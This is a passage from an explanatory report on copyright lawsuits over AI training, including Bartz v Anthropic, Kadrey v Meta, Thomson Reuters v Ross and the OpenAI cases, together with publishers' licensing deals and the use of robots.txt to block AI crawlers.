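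The second factor, the nature of the work, gives novels more protection than news reports or reference works, but it seldom decides a case. The third is the amount copied. Training copies whole works, which can weigh against developers, but judges also consider whether the purpose required that much and how much of the text reaches the public.

Most of the argument is about the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original. A model could harm an author by reproducing the author's book. It could also deprive the author of a licence fee, although this argument risks being circular, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee if the law requires one. A third harm is market dilution, in which AI-generated works flood the market, and the Copyright Office wanted courts to consider it.

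| Factor | Bartz v Anthropic, training copies | Kadrey v Meta | Thomson Reuters v Ross, trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Nature of the work | Owner | Owner | Developer |
| Amount used | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Effect on the market | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Owner |

The first and fourth factors went the same way in all three cases, and they decided the result each time.

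### Bartz v Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from shadow libraries. It had also bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a central library and trained models on some of them.

Judge William Alsup assessed each use separately. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and ruled it a fair use (Sookman, 2025). Scanning purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic replaced each print copy with a digital one and did not distribute any copies. But the company had no right to stock its library with pirated books. Alsup ordered a trial on those copies, according to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025).

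The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, which made the case easier for Anthropic. They did complain that Claude would produce competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and thought copyright law did not protect authors from that sort of competition.

He was much harsher about piracy. In a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that tracks AI lawsuits, he called pirating books that were available to buy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trained on the copies immediately and then discarded them. He did not need to rely on that view, because Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to train on them again.

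### Kadrey v Meta and market dilution

Two days later another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a case about 666 books by thirteen authors (a count from the trade news site PPC Land). Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, and found that the second fair use factor favoured the authors, according to the headnotes to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Chhabria, 2025). But he rejected Alsup's comparison with student writers and treated piracy differently, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted. He held that the source of the copies was relevant to fair use but did not settle the matter, because Meta had downloaded the books in order to train on them.

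The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had cost them licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because nobody had got Llama to produce more than about 50 words of any of the books, and he rejected the second as circular. He thought market dilution was a much better argument, but the authors had barely raised it and offered no meaningful evidence for it. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, they had to win the fourth fair use factor decisively because Meta's use was so transformative.

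Chhabria wrote that the ruling showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", not that Meta's training was lawful, Publishers Weekly reported. He thought training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many cases.

He reasoned that copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create, and that a model can weaken that incentive by producing endless competing works at almost no cost. The harm would vary by type of work. Readers of a famous novelist might not switch to machine-written books, but a beginner writing romances or spy stories could struggle to get noticed.

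The objection to this theory is that copyright has never protected authors from rivals who copy none of their expression. A crime writer who has read every Agatha Christie novel may win over her readers without owing her estate anything. Supporters of the theory reply that the developer, unlike the crime writer, made a copy, and that under the fourth fair use factor courts consider what would happen to the market if such copying became widespread. That seems a fair reading of the factor, but proof will be difficult. A plaintiff would have to show that it lost sales because the model was trained on protected books, since a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text could also flood the market.

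### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns a competing service, Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each judgment. Ross needed examples to teach its system which passages answered which questions, so it hired a contractor, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from judgments, and the contractor's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes.

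In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the second and third factors favoured Ross, but Bibas gave more weight to the other two. On the fourth factor, he accepted the argument about licence fees that Chhabria later called circular. Ballard Spahr quotes Bibas as writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

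The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026. It was the first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough to protect, and that Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's while trying to compete directly with it.

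The judges limited the decision's reach by noting that Ross's product was not generative AI, because it returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court emphasized this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expected plaintiffs to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

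Madigan (2026) makes the rights holders' case for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, takes the opposite side in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote that restates a point of law in a sentence or two is an obvious candidate for that rule.

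The ruling probably helps news publishers more than novelists. A chatbot that answers questions about current events competes with a newspaper somewhat as Ross competed with Westlaw, while a general-purpose model does not compete as directly with a particular novel. The decision does not bind the judges in California and New York who are hearing the cases against the leading laboratories.

### Why Anthropic settled

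Anthropic still faced piracy claims after Alsup's ruling on training. In July 2025 he allowed the three authors to represent all eligible owners of books in Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two shadow libraries that Anthropic had downloaded. This expanded the case from a handful of books to nearly half a million. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the decision, but trial was due in December, and the parties agreed on settlement terms in August.

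American law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages, which a court or jury sets within a fixed range without proof of loss. The range applies to each work, so the potential damages grew with the number of books.

| Award per work | Basis | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the infringer was innocent | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
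| About $3,000 | Settlement | About $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was wilful | $72.4 billion |

The settlement paid about 2 percent of the maximum per book. A one-in-48 chance of the maximum award would have had an expected cost of $1.5 billion, the same as the settlement. Settling could have been attractive to Anthropic even if it expected a much smaller award. A jury award averaging $10,000 per book, a fifteenth of the maximum, would have totaled $4.8 billion.

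The authors also had reasons to settle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that they could have lost at trial and received nothing. A verdict of many billions of dollars might also have failed on appeal, since some courts doubt that such large statutory damages across a class are constitutional.

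### The terms of the settlement

The $1.5 billion fund covers 482,460 works. To qualify, a book needed a standard commercial identifier and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. This excluded most of the seven million files, many of which were duplicates, foreign books or unregistered works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works, while valid opt-outs covered 1,802.

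The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million and got $101.6 million. After that and other approved costs, including a reserve for running the settlement, about $1.38 billion remains. That is roughly $2,860 for each listed work, or $3,130 if only the works claimed by April share it, before interest. Authors and publishers divide the payment by a default split or according to their contracts. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki.

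Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. The destruction probably has little effect on its models. The company told the court that it did not train any of its commercially released language models on those two datasets.

The agreement covers only Anthropic's past copying of the listed works. Owners can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. The $3,000 therefore compensates owners for past piracy and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

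Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*, 2025). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, granted final approval on 20 July 2026. Several appeals against the approval followed, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals.

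The settlement binds nobody else and sets no precedent. But any developer that used a shadow library can now estimate what a class action over the same books might cost, and plaintiffs' lawyers have a reason to look for more such developers.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The plaintiffs now include the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the digital publisher Ziff Davis and the non-profit Center for Investigative Reporting.

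The Times objects to the copying of millions of its articles for training, to verbatim passages in ChatGPT's answers, and to products that use its journalism to compete with it. The plaintiffs also object to retrieval. OpenAI and Microsoft reply that the models learn from the articles without reproducing them.

Publishers in the litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion. The total could be much smaller, because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for damages, and OpenAI can argue that a day's newspaper is a compilation. It could also be larger if a jury found wilful infringement.

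In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. They answered each other's motions on 23 October. PayAuthors, a site that tracks these lawsuits, reports in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. At that rate, about one in 830,000, a billion chats would yield some 1,200 copies. The figure helps OpenAI on the third fair-use factor and on direct substitution, but not against claims about copying for training or about summaries that make the original article unnecessary.

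The news publishers argued that neither training nor retrieval was fair use and that putting articles online had not given OpenAI an implied licence to copy them, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

On 6 November Stein allowed outside groups to file 56 amicus briefs, in which people who are not parties to a case advise the court. Creative coalitions including the News/Media Alliance, the Copyright Alliance and the Association of American Publishers supported the plaintiffs, as did the RIAA with the music publishers and SAG-AFTRA with the screenwriters' unions. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief on the same side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, library associations, the technology industry's trade bodies and the investment firm Khosla Ventures backed OpenAI and Microsoft.

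The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It thought training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Stein could adopt this distinction, which would not restrict training but would make publishers' current output more expensive to use.

### The Justice Department's intervention

On 1 September the Justice Department filed a 20-page statement of interest supporting OpenAI. Federal lawyers can submit such statements in private lawsuits, but Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, called this one highly unusual.

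The department argued that training is highly transformative and that its public benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). It warned that compulsory licensing would favour the largest technology companies and put American developers behind rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright. It called Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed", arguing that possible harm from future outputs has no place in a case-by-case analysis of the copying. It also said that Perlmutter's contrary view at the Copyright Office did not warrant deference.

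The Times replied that the administration was "siding with a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work those companies had taken, and that developers simply needed to pay fairly. Critics can also point to a weakness in the department's filing. The department was confident that requiring paid licences would harm American companies, but that harm depends on what licences would cost, and in a footnote it took no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or practically feasible.

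Stein does not have to follow the government's view. As of early December, he does not appear to have ruled on the motions or set a hearing date.

Book publishers have meanwhile adopted the dilution theory that the department attacked. They and several authors sued Meta over Llama in May 2026, and publishers sued Google over Gemini in July. Albanese reports that dilution is central to both suits. These plaintiffs have had a year to gather the evidence that Chhabria found missing.

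### Cases in Britain and the EU

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It kept a claim that the model was an infringing copy imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim in November 2025, holding that the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over images in which early versions of the model had reproduced its watermarks. Getty has appealed.

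A week after the London ruling, a Munich court reached a different conclusion in a case against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could repeat in response to simple requests. The judges held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying. They also held that the EU's text and data mining exception covered copying for analysis but not a lasting copy inside a model. They granted most of what GEMA had asked for, including an injunction, information about OpenAI's use of the lyrics, and damages. The decision was open to appeal.

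The GEMA and Getty judgments conflict less than they appear to. GEMA had proof that the model could reproduce particular texts, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs. A developer could therefore lose a case over a few heavily repeated works, such as hit songs, without the whole model counting as an unlawful copy.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, is the plaintiff in the first generative AI case at the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. It accuses Google of training Gemini on its articles and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions about EU law, and the Court of Justice's Grand Chamber, a panel reserved for important cases, heard argument on 10 March 2026, according to Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller.

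Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the EU on 3 November to set aside the two questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles in the case. His view that the text and data mining exception covers training was therefore only an aside. According to the Court's summary, liability for the chatbot's answers depends partly on whether the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, and partly on whether its answer reuses so much of the article's recognisable expression that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible steps to prevent them.

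The EU court adviser's opinion went against Google on Gemini's answers but was highly favorable to it on training. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) reported the opinion as a defeat for the company. The judges have not yet ruled.

### Whether any court has stopped a model

No court appears to have halted a training run or ordered a developer to withdraw a frontier model because of copyright, though some plaintiffs have sought similar orders. In March 2025, a California judge refused music publishers a preliminary injunction to keep Anthropic from training on their lyrics because they had not shown irreparable harm. A Delhi judge refused a similar request against OpenAI in the ANI case. One objector to the Bartz settlement wanted Anthropic to delete its models, but Judge Martínez-Olguín ruled that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies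 available under it.

The Munich order came closest to constraining frontier AI development, because it covered lyrics inside a model as well as ChatGPT's answers. But it concerned only nine songs. OpenAI could try to comply by filtering the lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers or removing them from the training data for later models, though a filter alone might not satisfy judges who regard the weights as a copy of the lyrics.

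American copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times asked in its original complaint for the destruction of models and training sets that contain its work. Such an order seems unlikely. Since 2006 the Supreme Court has required judges to weigh hardship and the public interest before they grant a permanent injunction, and a judge who found infringement could award damages or a continuing royalty instead. Judge Stein would also first have to accept that a model's weights are copies. Still, even a small chance of losing a flagship model could make a developer more willing to license copyrighted work.

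### What the cases have cost and changed

Anthropic could afford its settlement, which came to about 12 percent of the $13 billion funding round it announced in early September 2025, days before the terms became public. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four days after Alsup's preliminary approval. The timing gives no sign of a delay, though outsiders can't tell whether the model would have arrived sooner, or been better, if the company had kept the money.

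Ross closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it and before it had lost in court. It blamed the lawsuit for its failure to raise more money. Litigation can evidently close a small company by deterring investors, whereas the leading laboratories have kept raising money while facing many lawsuits at once.

The Bartz record contains the best evidence that copyright changed how a frontier developer gathered data. Anthropic became wary of pirated books for legal reasons and began buying print books in bulk, spending many millions of dollars. It did this before Bartz sued, so the change came from fear of liability rather than a court order. The legal risk made Anthropic's books more expensive and changed where it got them, but there is no evidence that it trained a smaller model as a result.

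Court rulings also usually come too late to affect the models in dispute, because training has already finished. The Times sued over models that OpenAI had released by 2023. Nearly three years and several generations of models later, the court has not ruled on fair use. A judgment can make a developer pay for past copying and change what it copies next, but lawyers' advice and settlement talks, which are mostly confidential, have quicker effects.

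The creative coalitions are responsible for only part of this pressure. The Authors Guild and GEMA sued OpenAI themselves, and the Guild supplied contact details that helped the Bartz administrator find authors. But three writers and their lawyers brought the Bartz case, and Thomson Reuters sued Ross three years before the Human Artistry Campaign existed. Copyright law gave these owners a right to sue without any campaign. The coalitions' briefs in the OpenAI litigation may influence Stein, but he would have to decide the same question without them.

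## Licence deals and the price of data

AI developers were paying for some data before any court had ruled on training. Rob Kelly, a former publishing executive, had logged 99 licence agreements by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The most expensive deals with a known price cost $50 million to $60 million a year. Developers are shifting their spending from training towards new articles that chatbots can draw on in their answers.

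### What developers have bought

Few licence prices are official. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list of more than 40 deals compiled by the public relations firm Everything-PR, gives a dollar figure for only about one in five, and most of those figures come from press reports that the companies have not confirmed.

| Deal | Value | Who gave the figure | Term | What the developer may do |
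|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Press | Not stated | Train on posts and use them in search |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | $250 million or more in total | Press | Five years | Show articles in answers and improve its products |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book | Authors and press | Three years | Train |
| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Press | Several years | Train and show excerpts |
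| Warner Music and Suno, 2025 | Undisclosed | Nobody | Undisclosed | Train a music generator |
| Disney and OpenAI, 2025 | $1 billion, invested by Disney | The companies | Three years | Generate characters, but not train |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Press | At least three years | Train and use articles in its chatbot |
| Associated Press and Anthropic, 2026 | Undisclosed | Nobody | Undisclosed | Use polling data in answers |

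The New York Times's licensing deal lets Amazon train its models on articles from the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa assistant, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). A Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, put the price at nearly 1 percent of the Times's 2024 revenue. One fee covers both uses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is for training.

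Licence prices drop quickly for publishers smaller than the largest English-language groups. OpenAI's first Indian deals, in September 2026, were reportedly worth about $5 million a year to the publisher of The Times of India and about $3 million a year to the Indian Express group.

Kelly found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals. His newsletter, Media & the Machine, counted 2 deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026 in its June count, *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). A developer needs to copy an old article only once to train on it, but a chatbot needs new articles to answer questions about the day's news.

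Book deals mostly cover AI training. HarperCollins asked authors of selected non-fiction titles whether they would accept the Microsoft licence, and split the $5,000 equally with those who did. Academic publishers licensed whole catalogues. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, told investors in 2024 that Microsoft would pay more than $10 million for initial access, with further payments to follow. The research group Ithaka S+R, which tracks such licences, expects them to bring the major publishers substantial short-term revenue.

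In music, licence deals came after lawsuits. In 2024, the major record labels sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written prompts. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner reached agreements with both companies the next month. Warner's deal with Udio lets artists opt in, according to *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Wolff, Sholder and Safran, 2026). Suno released its v6 models in September 2026 in partnership with Warner and two other music companies, and its chief product officer said the company would retire its earlier models (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026).

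Suno's new models are the clearest case of copyright pressure leading a developer to replace what it had built. But a music generator can get much of what it needs from a few large catalogues, while a general-purpose model draws on work from millions of owners. Even in music, deals with a few owners did not stop others from suing. In October the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno and, on the same day in the same court, Anthropic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs* (2026).

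The best-known film deal collapsed. The Walt Disney Company announced that users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, would be able to put more than 200 of its characters into short videos. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI was to pay for the licence entirely in warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The deal did not allow OpenAI to train on Disney's material, the radio station 92.9 The Wave reported. In March 2026 OpenAI said it would close Sora, and the partnership ended. The companies had never finalised the deal and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026).

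User-generated text has fetched some of the highest prices. Before its stock market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data contracts worth $203 million over two to three years, one of the few official totals. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, so the company is mainly selling a reliable feed of them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, largely for breach of its terms of use and unfair competition. The creative coalitions did little to create this part of the market.

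### Collective licences, marketplaces and payment per crawl

Direct contracts suit owners with lawyers and a large catalogue. Under a collective licence, one body licenses many owners' works and divides the fee among them. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, which already licenses copying in schools and offices, announced a licence for generative AI training in 2025, aimed at authors and publishers too small to negotiate alone. Owners choose whether to take part. No frontier developer appears to have said it has bought such a licence.

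American collectives have found buyers, but not among the leading laboratories. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance signed a deal with the AI company Bria that its roughly 2,200 members can join. Bria and the publisher split revenue equally, according to use. In November Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The collective's formula considers whether an AI product retrieved or displayed an article and whether it credited the publisher, according to Deck (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. An article used only to check a fact might earn less. Both schemes pay publishers when AI products use their work to produce answers, not for training.

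Microsoft has gone furthest among the big technology companies in paying for content by use. It runs a marketplace where publishers offer their content, with its own Copilot assistant as the first buyer. USA Today Co. and the Associated Press joined in late 2025, according to the trade publication Digiday. Amazon also pays the British newspaper group Reach by use.

Payment per crawl uses the web's existing protocols. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began testing it in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare sends back a "payment required" code and the site's price. If the crawler's operator has registered, the crawler can repeat the request with an offer to pay and receive the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site.

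A price per visit suits retrieval better than training. At one cent a page, a developer could copy an archive of a million articles for $10,000 and train on it for years, whereas a developer whose chatbot fetched the morning's news would have to pay again every day.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, lets a site add machine-readable terms to its robots.txt file, stating which uses it allows and what they cost. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, describes RSL as both an open standard and a non-profit collective that can negotiate for its members. Publishers including BuzzFeed and Vox Media joined within months, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. But Digiday pointed out that crawlers can ignore RSL just as they can ignore a plain request to stay out. None of the leading laboratories appears to have publicly agreed to pay on RSL's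 terms.

Publishers are also trying to bargain from a common position. In October 2026 the New York Times joined SPUR, a coalition seeking shared standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Shared standards will not raise prices much if developers can get the same text elsewhere. In November the Times and three other newspapers sued Brave, a search and browser company, accusing it of scraping news and selling it to AI companies including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

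### Why developers pay

Fear of litigation explains some deals well. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and dropped the case the following May in return for a commercial agreement. News Corp, The New York Times, USA Today Co., CNN and Reddit each license to one AI company while suing another. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, told CNBC in November 2026 that if companies would not pay for its journalism, "we'll sue you."

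The dates of the deals fit this explanation only in part. The Associated Press licensed its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, five months before The New York Times sued. Kelly counted 12 deals in 2023 and 28 in 2024, so deals did become more frequent after the Times sued. The number dipped in 2025, the year two California judges ruled for developers on training. The rulings may have eased the pressure, or the largest publishers may simply have signed already. Kelly projected 36 deals for 2026 in June of that year, before the appeals court ruled against Ross in September, so that decision cannot explain the projected recovery.

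Any such count covers only disclosed deals. JC Cangilla, who used to buy content for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Companies have more reason to announce a partnership with a famous newspaper than a purchase of obscure data. One seller told Kelly that an AI company had paid for a database of dog barks. News deals are therefore probably overrepresented on the public list, and a developer missing from it may still be buying data.

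Anthropic had no paid licence with a news publisher until November 2026. According to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), media executives said in August that the company believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans for licences. In October four Canadian news organisations sued it. Days before the American midterm elections it signed a deal with the Associated Press, and Claude gave up-to-the-minute polling data on election night. The lawsuit may have influenced the deal, but no existing training set could have supplied that night's data. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus still defended training as fair use, according to *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

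A need for good data can explain deals that the law does not require. Companies have signed at least six agreements for Wikipedia's content, although its free licence lets anyone reuse the text. They are presumably paying for fast, reliable delivery. Shutterstock sells captioned pictures, which image generators learn from. Magis' *AI Data Licensing Deals*, which draws on company filings, reports that revenue in the segment that includes Shutterstock's data sales grew from $15.9 million in 2021 to $137 million in 2023, and attributes very roughly $100 million of revenue to generative AI. Much of the segment's growth came before the best-known copyright suits.

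Developers may want better data even if they are not running short of it. Kelly thinks the models have not run out of material, because people record more of the world every year.

Kelly suspects that OpenAI, with 24 public deals, is buying goodwill as well as protection from lawsuits. Some of its agreements give publishers software credits and technical support, and the one with Village Media in Canada involved no reported cash. Google also pays publishers, but it described its first AI deals, in December 2025, as extensions of existing commercial partnerships rather than licences. That wording may matter in court, because the more developers pay for training licences, the easier it becomes for copyright owners to prove that unlicensed copying harms a real market. Judge Bibas accepted the market-harm argument in the Ross case.

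### Licence fees beside computing costs

Five of OpenAI's publisher deals have reported annual prices, which total about $80 million. These are the deals with News Corp, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and the two Indian groups. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The reported fees are less than 0.25 percent of those costs. For licence fees to reach 5 percent of costs, private deals would have to bring the total to roughly 20 times the reported sum.

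Across the industry, Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking* put the first 34 deals at $816 million a year and $2.92 billion in total commitments. Few deals have a public price, so these totals must rest partly on guesses, and the average of $24 million a year per publisher looks high beside the reported prices for mid-sized newspapers. Even so, OpenAI alone paid Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, about 20 times the $816 million in 2025.

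Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The $1.5 billion Bartz settlement is about 0.2 percent of that. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must still pay for the computing. Licence fees would matter more to its margins if demand slowed, but they would still be a small part of its costs.

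These comparisons understate what a duty to license everything would cost, because developers now pay for only a small part of what they train on. As a rough estimate, licensing the 482,460 books in the Bartz settlement at the HarperCollins price of $5,000 each for three years would cost $2.4 billion, or about $800 million a year. A leading laboratory could afford that, since it is about 2.4 percent of OpenAI's 2025 costs. But HarperCollins licensed selected older titles whose authors had agreed, and famous authors would ask for more or refuse. Reaching agreement with hundreds of thousands of owners could also take longer than the three years the licence lasts.

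### Who receives the money

News organisations account for 48 of the 91 public deals Kelly counted by June 2026, ahead of music and audio with 16 and images and video with 12. The money is nearly all profit for large publishers because they have already paid to produce their archives, and Kelly calls it "gravy, highly profitable". CJR reported that the vast majority of news publishers can afford neither formal deals nor lawsuits. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, told AdNews in *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that News Corp's OpenAI deal was an exception and that anyone expecting licences to save publishers was "absolutely kidding themselves".

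Schemes open to smaller publishers have been slow to pay. ProRata, which runs an AI answer engine, has promised to share half of its revenue with more than 500 publications, but as far as Kelly knew in September 2026, it had not yet paid them.

Even less is known about how much of the money reaches the people who made the work. The $2,500 that HarperCollins offered its authors is unusual because the split was public. Leidig and Hyde's opinion article *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* warns that freelancers and small publications could struggle to survive while the large groups collect the money. Reddit's licence fees go to the company rather than to the people who wrote the posts.

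In music, the dispute has reached court. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the American Federation of Musicians, the union for session players, accuses the record labels Universal and Warner of breaching a collective agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them. Houghton (2026) identifies the companies as Suno and Udio in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*. The labels had sued both companies for using recordings without permission or payment.

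## Blocked websites and models trained on less data

Most website owners will never receive a licence offer, but they can ask AI crawlers to stay away, and since 2023 many have. If enough of them did so and the crawlers obeyed, developers would have less text to train on, whatever courts and legislators decided. Researchers have measured how much of the web restricts AI crawlers and how models perform without the text on those sites. In the experiment closest to this scenario, removing 8 percent of a training corpus did not lower a small model's scores on general tests but lowered its scores in medicine by about two points.

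### What robots.txt can do

Each entry in a robots.txt file names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to mean all of them, and lists the parts of the site that it should not visit. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator writes software that fetches the file, finds the right entry and obeys it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the technical standard for the format, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

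AI companies run separate crawlers for different jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to index pages for ChatGPT's search feature, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when a user's question requires it. A website owner can refuse training and accept search, but only by naming the right crawlers in robots.txt, and a new company's crawler can access the site until the owner learns about it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

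Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that did so lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land.

A firewall is stronger because it blocks crawlers at the server, provided it recognises them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, changed its default settings on 15 September 2026. For domains that join after that date, it blocks training crawlers on pages with advertising unless the owner opts out. Customers who choose to block training now also block crawlers that combine training with search, and Cloudflare puts Google's main crawler in that group.

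### The 2024 audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) was the first large audit of these refusals. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, studied 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used the Internet Archive's copies of each site to track its robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from 2016 to April 2024.

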